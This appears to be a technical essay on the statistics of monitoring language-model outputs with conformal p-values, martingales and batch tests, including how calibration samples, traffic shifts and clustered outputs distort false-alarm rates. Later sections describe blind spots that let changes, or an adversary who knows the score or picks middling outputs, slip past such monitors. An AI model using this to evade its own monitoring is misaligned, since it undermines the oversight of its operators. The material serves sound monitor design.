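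*A nonparametric control chart based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (2008) therefore favors looking at run lengths for a given reference sample, and using percentiles rather than averages because the distribution is so skewed. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) adds that factories usually keep a chart running for some time without new estimates, even after it signals, and sometimes base several charts on the same estimates. Monitoring a language model is probably similar. If ten monitors are calibrated on the same 999 outputs, an unusual sample may miscalibrate several of them at once.

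The remedy in that literature is to set a minimum run length and the share of reference samples that may fall short of it. In the running example, an operator could require that 95% of calibration samples give an average of at least 100 days between false alarms.

### A higher threshold, a stricter cutoff or more data

To meet that requirement, the operator sets the threshold as if the true rate were the upper 95% limit for q, which is 1.57%. At that rate, the probability of 25 or more flags in 1,000 outputs is 1.7%, and the probability of 26 or more is 0.98%. The alarm threshold is therefore 26, three flags higher than the one from the urn's law. If the requirement must hold for 99% of calibration samples instead of 95%, the limit is 1.87% and the threshold is 30.

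A threshold of 26 lowers the average false-alarm rate to about 0.3%, so most operators are using a higher threshold than they need. They can't know this, though, because the 999 scores don't show whether their own cutoff is high or low. The guarantee also doesn't cover the unluckiest 5% of samples. At the 99th percentile of samples, false alarms still occur on 6% of normal days.

Alternatively, the operator can keep the usual threshold of 19 and make the cutoff stricter. If the monitor flags only outputs that score above the fifth-highest calibration score, the true flag rate is at most 1% for 97% of calibration samples. For those samples, the binomial calculation does not understate the chance of a false alarm. A normal day then produces five flags on average instead of ten. Which option is better at detecting novel outputs depends on whether they score above nearly everything in the calibration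 sample or only moderately high.

More calibration data reduces the problem. With 9,999 scores, the upper 95% limit for q falls to 1.17%. An operator whose q is at that limit would get false alarms on 2.9% of normal days with the urn's threshold of 19, and on fewer than 1% with a threshold of 21. A guarantee for one sample therefore adds two flags to the urn's threshold instead of three, and the resulting threshold falls from 26 to 21.

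If the operator recalibrates every month on new outputs known to be normal, the long-run share of false alarms approaches 0.96% at a threshold of 23, because good and bad calibration samples average out over time. A bad sample still affects every batch that month. If the old sample is still representative, merging it with the new one is better than discarding it.

Past batches also help estimate the operator's own q, because the flagged share converges to it over many normal days, as Marques F. proves. After 30 days, the share has a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. A share of 1.6% could come from the calibration sample or from a change in traffic, and a second calibration sample from the same weeks as the first can distinguish the two. If the flagged share against the second sample is close to 1%, the first sample was unrepresentative by chance. If it stays near 1.6%, the traffic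 has probably changed since those weeks.

### Calibration-conditional p-values

The threshold of 26 is valid only for a count at one flag rate. Bates and colleagues wanted p-values that an operator could use at any rate and in any later procedure. They replace each conformal p-value with a larger, adjusted one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the adjusted p-values are valid for every t between 0 and 1 at once, meaning that a normal output has an adjusted p-value of at most t with probability at most t. Given the calibration sample, the adjusted p-values of independent outputs are independent, so textbook methods apply.

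The adjustment works as follows.

1. Consider n independent uniform random numbers in increasing order. These have the same distribution as the true rates above the highest calibration score, the second-highest and so on.
2. Find limits b₁ to bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all n ordered numbers stay below their limits at once.
3. Replace the p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

Much depends on the shape of the limits. Bates and colleagues recommend a generalised Simes inequality, which keeps the limits low for small p-values. With their usual setting, the limit for small i is close to

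bᵢ ≈ [ln(1/δ) + (i − 1) ln 2] / (n/2)

For 999 calibration scores and a δ of 10%, the smallest p-value, 0.001, becomes 0.0046. The fourth-smallest becomes 0.0088 and the fifth-smallest 0.0101. An operator who flags adjusted p-values up to 1% therefore flags only outputs above the fourth-highest calibration score. This threshold is stricter because the guarantee covers all rates at once. If it had to hold only at 1%, the sixth-highest score would be enough for 90% confidence. A second version of the adjustment, tuned by simulation, follows the Simes limits at the smallest p-values and is tighter for moderately small ones.

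Bates and colleagues simulated 100 practitioners to see how often ordinary conformal p-values fail an individual user. Each practitioner had a separate data set, with 1,000 cases for training the score and 1,000 for calibration, and 100 test sets of 1,000 cases, 10% of them novel. All of them used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to pick out suspicious cases, with a 10% limit on the expected share of false picks. With ordinary p-values, the average share across practitioners was within the limit, but more than a tenth of the practitioners exceeded it. With the adjusted p-values, at least 90 of the 100 stayed within it.

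The same comparison on seven public data sets, with a limit of 20%, shows that the adjustment can greatly reduce the share of novel cases found. On mammography data, ordinary p-values left the unluckiest tenth of practitioners with at least 28.6% false picks. The adjustment brought this down to 17%, but the share of novel cases found also fell, from 17.6% to 5.9%. That share fell from 41.7% to 9.6% for handwritten digits, but only from 98.1% to 98.0% on Shuttle, where the score separates the cases almost perfectly. The adjustment misses many more novel cases when they don't stand far above the calibration scores, which is the more likely situation for a monitor looking for subtle changes in a language model.

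For a batch alarm at one fixed rate, adjusting the threshold is simpler and wastes less. The adjusted p-values are useful when the operator also wants to use the same calibration sample for months to sort through individual outputs.

### An alarm for someone who looks every day

Even a test with a false alarm rate of exactly 1% will almost certainly raise a false alarm if the operator repeats it for long enough. With a fresh calibration sample each day and a threshold of 23, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 normal days is 62%. This is acceptable if a false alarm takes up an hour of someone's time, but not if it shuts the model down.

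A test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the assumption that the scores are exchangeable. The bets have fair odds under that assumption, so whatever has happened so far, the expected wealth after the next bet equals the current wealth. Ville's inequality, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use for this purpose, then gives

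P(the wealth ever reaches A) ≤ 1/A

Suppose the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stops on reaching A. Fair bets can't change the expected wealth, so it is still 1. If the gambler reaches A with probability P, the expected wealth is at least A × P, so P is at most 1/A. An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, no matter how long the operator watches or how often they look.

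For the bets to be fair, the gambler needs to know the distribution of the next p-value given all earlier ones. *Retrain or not retrain*, by Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), gets this from a calibration sample that grows. Each new score is ranked among all scores so far, itself included, and then joins the sample:

pₙ = (number of scores above Sₙ + θₙ × number of scores equal to Sₙ) / n

Here θₙ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and both counts run over the first n scores. If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform.

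Three scores are enough to see why. The second score ranks first or second among the first two, and the third ranks first, second or third among all three. Each of the 2 × 3 = 6 combinations corresponds to exactly one of the six orderings of the scores. The orderings are equally likely, so each combination has probability 1/6 = 1/2 × 1/3, and the two ranks are independent. The same counting works for any n. The random number θₙ then spreads each rank evenly over an interval of length 1/n, which turns a uniform rank into a uniform p-value.

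The gambler can now bet on small p-values. *Testing randomness* (2019) allows any betting function chosen before the next p-value arrives, including one that depends on earlier p-values. A simple bet for the running example doubles the wealth if the next p-value is at most 1% and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 otherwise. The average factor is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.98/0.99 = 1, so the bet is fair. A batch with 21 such flags multiplies the wealth by 2²¹ × (0.98/0.99)⁹⁷⁹, or about 101, just enough for an alarm on the first day.

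Today's 21 flags would not do that, because they were counted against the fixed calibration sample. If the sample grew with each output, each high score would make the next output harder to flag, and the same day would produce about 16 flags and a wealth of about 3. So the martingale and the batch threshold give the same result for today.

### What goes wrong with a fixed sample

With a fixed calibration sample, the p-values follow the urn, in which one flag makes the next more likely. Odds based on a constant 1% are then unfair. Given the sample, the true flag rate is q, and the logarithm of the wealth changes by an average of

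q × ln 2 + (1 − q) × ln(0.98/0.99)

per output. This is positive when q is above 1.44%, as it is for about 9% of calibration samples. For these operators the wealth grows without limit on perfectly normal traffic, and a false alarm is certain to come. At a q of 1.57%, it typically takes five or six days. Ville's inequality promised a chance of at most 1%.

Cleverer betting makes this worse. A gambler who learns from past p-values how to bet will eventually exploit any difference between q and 1%, and almost every calibration sample has one. The resulting alarm is correct in the sense that the live scores don't match the nominal rate, but the mismatch comes from the draw of the calibration sample, not from any change in the model or its users.

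The urn also provides a repair for operators who want to keep a fixed cutoff. Let π be the urn's current chance of a flag, (k + s)/(n + 1 + i) after s flags in i outputs. A bet that doubles the wealth on a flag and multiplies it by (1 − 2π)/(1 − π) otherwise is fair at every step under exchangeability, so Ville's inequality applies again. Because the odds change with the flag count, this bet protects an operator with an unlucky calibration sample. It also makes the alarm slower to respond to a real and lasting rise in flags, because π gradually moves toward the new rate.

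Published monitors often use a fixed calibration sample, and their papers acknowledge the gap this leaves. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compares the scores of four harmful-text classifiers with their scores on a fixed set of 500 harmless examples. The monitor runs 50 martingales, starting a new one at every step and dropping the oldest. Leong doesn't prove that the p-values are valid given the past, but reports false alarms on at most 1% of 200 normal streams per classifier. However, Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores, so the fixed set is the whole population and there is no difference between nominal and true rates for the martingales to detect. Streams of new harmless prompts would be a much harder test.

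Other shortcuts have similar effects. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) study a monitor for forecasting models that ranks each score among the latest 250 and resets the wealth to 1 after an alarm. They note that either change alone removes the proven bound from Ville's inequality, and that dependence between successive scores in live data is a separate problem.

### Restarts and change detection

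A martingale stays valid forever, but it becomes nearly useless after a while because its wealth shrinks on normal days. On an average normal day, with ten flags, the simple doubling bet multiplies the wealth by 0.044. After 30 such days the wealth is about 10⁻⁴¹, and the gambler would need more than 21 days with 21 flags each to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues measured the same decline for a more cautious betting scheme, whose median wealth after a million normal observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰.

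The method can be very quick at the start. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, ran a martingale on the prediction errors for about 1,100 more white wines, and then switched to red ones. The wealth rose to around 10⁷⁰. In a larger set of simulations with an alarm at 100, the median delay after the switch ranged from 29 to 720 wines, depending on the score. With some scores, the wealth eventually stopped growing because the sample had taken in so many red wines that they counted as normal.

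The classical way to handle the decline is to compare the wealth with its own earlier values. The CUSUM procedure, which E. S. Page introduced for factories in 1954, raises an alarm when the wealth has grown by a factor of c since any earlier moment. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth factors since all earlier moments and raises an alarm when the sum reaches c. Under exchangeability, both run for at least c observations on average before a false alarm. With c at 100,000, that average is at least 100 days in the running example. The doubling bet would reach c after two or three consecutive days with 21 flags each.

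An average run length can be much longer than a typical run, as already seen in control charts. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with c set to one million. The mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations, but the median was 0.78 million, and a quarter of the runs ended before 0.32 million.

As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, the operator also has to choose between the two kinds of promise. A finite average run length means that a false alarm will come eventually, because if the chance of ever raising one were below 100%, some runs would never end and the average would be infinite.

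Their own method can give either guarantee and reacts much faster to late changes. It divides the starting capital among infinitely many gamblers, one starting at each observation, with stakes fixed in advance. A gambler who starts shortly before the change has lost almost nothing by then. If the stakes add up to at most 1, the total wealth, including money not yet bet, obeys Ville's inequality. If every gambler gets a stake of 1 instead, the method controls the average run length.

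Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a standard conformal martingale's detection delay can be proportional to the time before the change, whereas the delay for theirs is proportional to the logarithm of that time. In simulations where the mean of normally distributed data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, restarts shortened the median delay by a factor of about 350 when the change came at the latest time they tried. Their theory assumes independent observations before and after the change, with no gradual drift.

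Ville's limit is also higher than necessary. For one conformal test at the 5% level, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) estimates that a wealth of 18.7 is enough where the inequality requires 20, and that 11.2 is enough if the test covers only 200 observations. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*. They simulate many normal runs of the planned length, record the highest wealth in each, and use a high percentile of these values as the limit. With a growing calibration sample the simulation is easy, since the p-values of a normal run are independent uniform random numbers. The simulated limit holds only for the planned length, so an operator who calibrates it for a year must stop or start again after a year.

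Much of this is available in nonconform, the Python package that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe. It computes calibration-conditional p-values with a chosen δ and offers several martingales with alarms based on Ville's inequality, CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts or restarts. Its example code for martingales uses p-values from a fixed calibration sample and sets the alarm threshold at 100. Hennhöfer and colleagues call the wealth curves from such a sample illustrative and state that Ville's bound requires bets that are fair given the past. An operator who copies the example gets a working alarm, but no guarantee that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

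## What a count of flags detects and what it misses

The Pólya urn gives the rate at which normal batches cause false alarms. It doesn't model novel outputs, so an operator has to add an assumption about their scores to estimate how often the alarm will miss them. The most favorable assumption is that every novel output gets a flag.

Suppose 13 of today's 1,000 outputs are novel and all 13 are flagged. The alarm threshold is 23, so the alarm goes off if at least ten of the 987 normal outputs are flagged too. Song and colleagues prove that the p-values of the normal outputs have the same joint distribution as in a batch of 987 normal outputs alone, as long as they are exchangeable with the calibration sample, so the calculation with slips of paper still works. At least ten normal outputs are flagged when at most nine of the top 19 normal scores come from the calibration sample, which has a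 probability of 49%.

So even when the monitor flags every novel output, novel outputs have to make up about 1.3% of the batch for an even chance of an alarm. The chance is 6% with five novel outputs, 25% with ten, and about 90% with 18. If the batch is a random sample from a million outputs a day, 1.3% means 13,000 novel outputs a day. Anthropic's jailbreak defence refused 0.05% of queries in its live trial. If the share of such queries rose tenfold, a batch of 1,000 would contain about five, and the alarm would go off on fewer than one day in ten.

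The 49% is again an average over calibration samples, and the operators with the fewest false alarms miss the most. An operator whose true flag rate is 0.54%, the lower 5% point, hardly ever has a false alarm, but has only about a 5% chance of an alarm on a day with 13 novel outputs. At the upper 5% point, a true rate of 1.57%, that chance is about 95%.

If the monitor flags half of the novel outputs, they have to make up about 2.6% of the batch to have an even chance of triggering the alarm. If it flags one in ten, they have to make up about 14%. Novel outputs flagged at the same 1% rate as normal ones don't raise the count.

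### Sample sizes, flag rates and scores

The table gives the share of outputs that must be novel to trigger an alarm when the monitor flags every novel output. The nominal flag rate and the limit on false alarms are both 1%.

| Calibration scores | Batch size | Threshold | Share for an even chance | Share for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 100 | 5 | 4% | 5% |
| 999 | 1,000 | 23 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
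| 9,999 | 1,000 | 19 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 999 | 10,000 | 192 | 0.96% | 1.3% |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | 136 | 0.37% | 0.54% |
| 99,999 | 10,000 | 126 | 0.26% | 0.40% |

Increasing only the batch tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, helps about as much as increasing only the calibration sample tenfold. With 999 calibration scores, increasing the batch further does almost nothing, because the share needed for an even chance of detection never falls below about 0.9%. Increasing both samples tenfold reduces that share from 1.3% to 0.37%.

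The best flag rate depends on how high the novel outputs score. If they score above every calibration score, a rate of 0.1% is best. Six novel outputs in a batch of 1,000 then give an even chance of an alarm, compared with 13 at a rate of 1% and 27 at 5%. If the novel outputs instead score like normal outputs from the top 5%, an even chance still takes 27 of them at a rate of 5%, but about 70 at 1% and more than 400 at 0.1%.

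AUROC, which developers often use to judge a monitor, can be very misleading here. It is the probability that a random novel output scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose one monitor scores 80% of novel outputs above all normal ones and scores the other 20% like normal outputs. Another ranks novel outputs evenly among the top fifth of normal ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. At a flag rate of 1%, the first monitor flags about 80% of novel outputs and needs 16 in a batch for an even chance of an alarm. The second flags 5% and needs about 330.

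Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, found the same problem when the aim is to pick out individual cases. In their simulations, scores with equal AUROC differed by tens of percentage points in the share of novel cases detected, because that share depends on how many of those cases stand out at very low false-positive rates.

Another example uses 1,000 calibration scores, a batch of 1,000, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit on the expected share of false picks. If ten novel cases beat every calibration score, the procedure finds all ten. If there are only five such cases, it selects them only when at least five normal cases also beat every calibration score. That happens in about one batch in 32, so the procedure finds 3.1% of the novel cases on average.

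With ten such outputs, the procedure seems much better than the count, which raises the alarm only 25% of the time, but the procedure is also allowed more false alarms. Every pick from a normal batch is false, so a limit of 10% allows picks from up to one normal batch in ten. At the batch alarm's limit of 1%, the procedure would need about 100 outputs above every calibration score.

### Tests that use all the scores

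A count at a 1% flag rate treats p-values of 0.02 and 0.9 alike. Other tests use the size of every p-value, so they can add up many small differences. Fisher's combination test uses the statistic

T = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ)

A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to T, and a p-value of 0.001 adds 13.8. If the p-values are independent and uniform, T has a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, mean 2m and variance 4m. For a batch of 1,000, the textbook critical value for a 1% limit is 2,150.

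Conformal p-values from one calibration sample aren't independent, and the urn gives the exact dependence between any two of them. A second normal output falls into the same gap as the first with probability 2/(n + 2), and into each of the other n gaps with probability 1/(n + 2). The second p-value therefore behaves as if it were a copy of the first with probability 1/(n + 2) and otherwise a fresh draw from all n + 1 values. It follows that the correlation already found for flags holds for any function G that isn't constant:

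correlation of G(p₁) and G(p₂) = 1/(n + 2)

Bates and colleagues prove that if any transformation G is applied to the p-values and the results are summed over the batch, the variance of the sum is about 1 + γ times what it would be under independence, where γ = m/n. They conclude that no transformation of the p-values removes the problem. A count of flags is the special case in which G is 1 for p-values up to the nominal flag rate and 0 above it.

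They then calculate how often Fisher's test gives a false alarm. Let z be the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with the intended probability, so z is 1.645 for 5%. As both samples grow with a fixed ratio γ, the real rate approaches

P(standard normal variable > z / √(1 + γ))

When the batch is three times the size of the calibration sample, √(1 + γ) is 2, and a test designed for a 5% error rate has an actual error rate of 20.5%. As the batch grows further, the error rate approaches 50%. In the running example, a test designed for a 1% error rate has an actual rate of about 5%.

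The error for a single calibration sample can be far worse. With γ = 3, one sample in ten gives the 5% test an error of at least 71.7%, and this figure approaches 100% as the batch grows.

Dividing T by √(1 + γ) seems an obvious correction, but it also shrinks the mean. In the running example, T would have to reach about 3,040, nearly 12 standard deviations above its mean, so the alarm would almost never go off. The right correction leaves the mean alone and stretches only the distance above it. If χ² is the textbook critical value, the operator should raise the alarm when

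T ≥ √(1 + γ) × χ² − 2m × (√(1 + γ) − 1)

In the running example, this correction raises the critical value from 2,150 to 2,212. Bates and colleagues checked the correction in simulations with 100,000 calibration scores and batches ranging from one-eighth to eight times that size.

The corrected critical value limits the false-alarm rate only on average across calibration samples. To limit the rate for a share 1 − δ of those samples, the formula needs 1 + √γ × z′/z in place of √(1 + γ), where z′ is the value a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. In the running example, keeping false alarms to 1% for 95% of calibration samples requires a critical value of 2,256.

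### Which test suits which change

The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney rank-sum test ranks all the scores together and adds up the ranks of the batch. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* shows that this is equivalent to averaging the conformal p-values. In the running example, the average is about 0.50 on a normal day, and a 1% test raises the alarm when it is 0.47 or lower.

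An operator can also test for changes in the middle of the distribution by applying the batch p-value from *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* to the batch's median score instead of a high one.

Two kinds of change show how much the choice matters. In the first, 13 novel outputs score higher than every calibration output. In the second, 200 novel outputs score like the upper half of normal outputs, so each looks quite ordinary. The table gives the approximate chance of an alarm in the running example, with a 1% limit on false alarms.

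| Test | 13 outputs above every calibration score | 200 outputs like the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Count at a 1% flag rate | 49% | 3% |
| Fisher's test, corrected | 22% | 70% |
| Rank-sum test | 3% | 94% |
| Median of the batch | 2% | 94% |

The count works best when a few outputs stand out clearly, and is nearly useless when many are slightly unusual. Fisher's test is a reasonable compromise. When a small share of the batch scores like the higher of two random normal outputs, the rank-sum test is provably at least as powerful as any other test based on ranks.

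The rank-sum test can also miss changes in the tails. *Finding Distributions that Differ* simulated 30 reference values from one normal distribution and 30 new values from another with the same mean but a different spread. A test on the 80% quantile detected the difference much more often than the rank-sum test. The quantile test had little power when it used the median, which is the same for both distributions.

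Pooling evidence can make up for weak scores. Bates and colleagues divided test data into groups of ten, combined the p-values in each group with Fisher's test, and looked for groups that contained novel cases. On the mammography data, they found 60% of the affected groups, compared with 17.6% of individual novel cases using ordinary p-values, even with a stricter limit on false picks. The design they followed made half of the cases in each affected group novel, so these groups were much easier to spot than a day with 1% novel outputs would be.

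If an operator runs every test because they don't know which change to expect, reporting the most striking result produces too many false alarms. ACODE, the method introduced in *Collective Outlier Detection*, avoids this by setting aside some normal data for tuning. It mixes the calibration sample with the batch, tries every combination of score and test on the mixture, and keeps the one that finds the most novel cases. It separates the two groups for the final test only after making this choice. As in AdaDetect, this keeps the normal cases exchangeable.

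ACODE uses closed testing to compute lower limits on the number of novel cases in a batch. In an experiment with particle collisions, with batches of 10,000 events and a calibration sample of 1,000, these limits were much more informative than the number of events the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could pick out, especially when they were based on the rank-sum or Fisher test. A test of the whole batch is therefore the better choice for an operator who needs to know how serious a change is but not which outputs caused it.

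### Changes that leave the scores alone

None of these tests can detect a change that leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows how large such a change can be. The data are pairs (X, Y) from a two-variable Gaussian distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 1/2. The score is the probability density of Y given X, computed with full knowledge of this distribution. A pair counts as unusual if Y is far from its predicted value, X/2.

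After 10,000 pairs, the means jump to (20, 10). The old and new pairs form two separate clouds, but the best prediction of Y is still X/2, because 10 + (X − 20)/2 = X/2. The prediction errors have the same distribution as before, so the p-values stay uniform, and no test that uses only these p-values can detect the change. A test martingale on them kept falling, as it does on normal data.

A much smaller jump, to (2, 2), is easy to detect. The best prediction becomes X/2 + 1, so the old prediction is too low by 1 on average. The martingale rose above 10²⁵⁵. A monitor with a 1% flag rate would flag about 7.8% of the new pairs, or 78 in a batch of 1,000.

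Hallberg Szabadváry also offers a defence of the method. After the jump to (20, 10), prediction intervals for Y still contain the true value at the stated rate and are no wider than before, so the forecaster's errors about the data don't affect the predictions.

That is a good reply for someone who only wants to predict Y, but it helps much less if the monitor is supposed to find harm. Suppose a monitor measures how surprising a model's answer is, given the request. If users switch from asking for recipes to asking for malware, and the model answers both in its usual way, the answers are no more surprising than before. The monitor still flags 1% of outputs and its false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the harm lies in the requests, which the score does not measure. The reply applies only if the operator wants to know whether the model has started to answer the same requests differently.

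A follow-up paper, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, measures how much of a change a score can miss. Let P be the old distribution of the data and T the new one. Let Q be the distribution closest to T among those with the same scores as P. With D as the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another,

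D(P, T) = D(P, Q) + D(Q, T)

The term D(P, Q) is the hidden part of the change, and D(Q, T) is the part that appears in the scores.

Suppose a monitor gives only two scores, high and low. In the calibration traffic, 1% of outputs score high, and the rest are split evenly between cooking and travel. Today, 3% score high, and the rest are 90% about cooking and 10% about travel. If the high-scoring outputs are otherwise unchanged, the visible part of the difference is 0.009 and the hidden part is 0.506, so any test that uses only this score misses more than 98% of the difference.

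Hallberg Szabadváry demonstrates the effect with images. A classifier recognised handwritten digits with 92.6% accuracy, and the score was its confidence in its best guess. Hallberg Szabadváry then replaced each digit in a test stream with a random choice from the five handwritten letters whose scores were closest to its own. The stream now contained only letters, but the test martingale behaved just as it did on digits. The martingale quickly detected a stream of unmatched letters. Ordinary changes in traffic won't match the scores so precisely, but someone who knows which score is used could match them deliberately.

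The hidden part disappears if the score is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an output is under the new distribution than under the old one. This works for only one new distribution, which the operator must know in advance. AdaDetect comes close to the likelihood ratio without that knowledge, because its classifier learns from the batch. A classifier that can tell letters from digits would give the substituted letters high scores, but if the change is subtle, the batch may contain too few examples for the classifier to learn it.

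A simpler remedy is to use several scores. In the Gaussian example, a second score, the distance of each pair from the old means, adjusted for the correlation, detects the jump to (20, 10). If an operator gives two monitors a false-alarm limit of 0.5% each, the threshold for each rises from 23 to 25. This small increase is worthwhile if the second monitor measures something different, such as the topic of the request. Changes that affect neither score will still go undetected.

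### Too few flags

A count far below ten is also evidence of a change. In the running example, an alarm at one flag or fewer has a false-alarm rate of about 0.57%. With an upper threshold of 26 as well, the total false-alarm rate stays below 1%.

This lower alarm is likely to sound only if the flags almost disappear. The chance of an alarm is about 8% if the flag rate halves and about 74% if it falls to a tenth of its usual level. An unusually high cutoff also makes low counts more common on normal days. At a true flag rate of 0.54%, about 3% of normal days have one flag or none.

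A very low count may come from a broken monitor that gives every output the same default score, a script that sends one ordinary request thousands of times, or someone choosing outputs that look normal. *Collective Outlier Detection* simulates an adversary who repeatedly generates three normal cases and keeps the one closest to the boundary a classifier has drawn around normal data. Each case looks ordinary, but together their scores vary too little. Five standard tests, including Fisher's and the rank-sum test, failed to detect this, but a test that first estimated the distribution of the novel scores from the mixed data succeeded.

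The urn allows a simpler check, because the operator can paint any set of gaps red. For example, the operator can count the outputs with p-values above 25% and up to 75%. On a normal day there are 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 22, and an alarm at about 553 has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If someone generates three normal outputs and always keeps the one with the middle score, its p-value falls in this range 69% of the time instead of 50%. The alarm has an even chance of going off if such outputs make up about 28% of the batch. At that share, the usual count would drop only from ten flags to about seven, and neither its upper nor its lower alarm would be likely to go off.

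## How live traffic changes the number of flags

So far we have assumed that the normal outputs in a batch are exchangeable with the calibration sample, so any surplus of flags comes from chance or from novel outputs. Live traffic breaks this assumption in ordinary ways, each of which changes the expected number of flags, the spread of the count around that number, or both. If the expected number rises, alarms keep coming until someone recalibrates, whereas if only the spread grows, the count triggers an alarm one day and returns to normal the next.

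| Departure | Expected number of flags | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of users or tasks | Rises or falls | Changes with the expected number |
| Clusters of similar outputs | Stays the same | Grows |
| Daily and seasonal cycles | Stays the same over a whole cycle, changes on a given day | Grows |
| New model version, system prompt or tool | Jumps up or down | Changes with the expected number |
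| Feedback from the monitor | Drifts | Grows, because batches depend on each other |
| People who adapt to the monitor | Can move either way | Grows |

### A different mix of users or tasks

The flag rate of the whole traffic is an average over groups of users or tasks. If group g makes up a share w of the traffic and has a flag rate r, then

expected number of flags = m × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)

Suppose programmers made up 2% of the traffic when the operator collected the calibration sample, the monitor flags 5% of the outputs they receive, and the overall rate was 1%. The rate for everyone else is then (1% − 0.02 × 5%) / 0.98, or 0.92%. If programmers' share of the traffic grows to 10% and no user or model changes its behaviour, the overall rate rises to 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.92% = 1.33%. The monitor then raises 13.3 flags a day on average instead of 10, and the count reaches the alarm threshold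 of 23 on about 6% of days instead of 1%.

The number of flags can also fall. If a group that the monitor never flags grows from nothing to half the traffic, the expected number drops to five. The alarm then needs about 18 novel outputs, up from 13, for an even chance of going off.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measured how quickly such a mix can change. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, leaving out anyone who had used it in the three months before. A language model sorted the conversations by purpose. Between the first ten days and the last ten, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. If a monitor in April flagged 5% of the responses to writing and editing requests and 1% of all outputs, the rise in those requests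 alone would increase the expected count in a batch of 1,000 from 10 to 12.3.

Individual users hardly changed over the same period. Most of the change in traffic came from new users who had different habits from the start. A calibration sample from April may therefore still describe April's users well in September, even though it no longer describes the traffic as a whole.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared samples of 1,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used MAUVE, a similarity score that is near 1 for samples from the same source and near 0 for very different ones. Random splits of the data scored 0.96 on average. Samples from different periods within about a year scored 0.54, and the similarity fell as the gap grew. Samples from different user groups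 scored 0.61, and samples from different regions scored only 0.05. Opening a service in a new country may therefore change a monitor's scores more than months of gradual drift. But these numbers can't be converted into a number of flags, because MAUVE compares the prompts themselves and a monitor's score may respond to only some of the differences.

Flag rates from a fixed classifier are closer to what an operator would see. *ShareChat* (2025), which introduces another conversation data set, reports that OpenAI's moderation classifier flags 2.9% of user messages in that set, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. With the same classifier and cutoff, a thousand messages would produce about 29 flags if they came from the ShareChat set and about 60 if they came from WildChat.

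Groups can differ by much more than a factor of two. In *CHOIR*, Rafe and Das (2026) used police records of 4.04 million Texas crashes to audit models that predict how badly drivers are hurt. Each model gives a range of injury levels, and a single cutoff is set on the calibration sample so that the range misses the recorded level for 10% of drivers. A miss corresponds to a flag. With a standard statistical model, the miss rate was 15.9% for motorcyclists and 17.8% for drivers who wore no seat belt. With a machine-learning model trained to give extra weight to rare, severe injuries, the rates were 41.7% and 62.6%. The overall rate was still 10% because these two groups are small.

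Rafe and Das then took a cutoff for the second model from 200 counties and applied it to 54 others. The miss rate across all the new records was 12%, close to the 10% target, but in the median county it was 33.7%. A batch of 1,000 records from that county would hold about 337 misses instead of 100. The small rural counties did worst, while the largest were close to the target or better. This model was the worst calibrated of the seven in the audit, so the gap is probably unusually large. But an operator who uses one cutoff for many customers could have the same problem on a smaller scale and not notice it if the overall miss rate is close to the target.

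### Outputs that come in clusters

Outputs from the same conversation tend to get similar scores. If a batch consists of sessions with b outputs each, and the flags of two outputs in the same session have correlation ρ, the variance that comes from the batch itself is

mα(1 − α) × [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

With 100 sessions of ten outputs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor in brackets is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The expected number of flags is still ten, but the batch's own variance rises from 9.9 to about 54. The calibration sample adds another 9.9 if its outputs come from separate sessions, so the total standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 8.0.

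How often the count reaches 23 depends on how outputs in the same session are related. In a simple model, each session has a shared result, flagged or not, and each output takes that result with 71% probability and otherwise gets its own. This gives the required correlation of 0.5. The alarm goes off on about 8% of ordinary days in this model, and the operator would have to raise the threshold from 23 to about 35 to bring that rate back to 1%.

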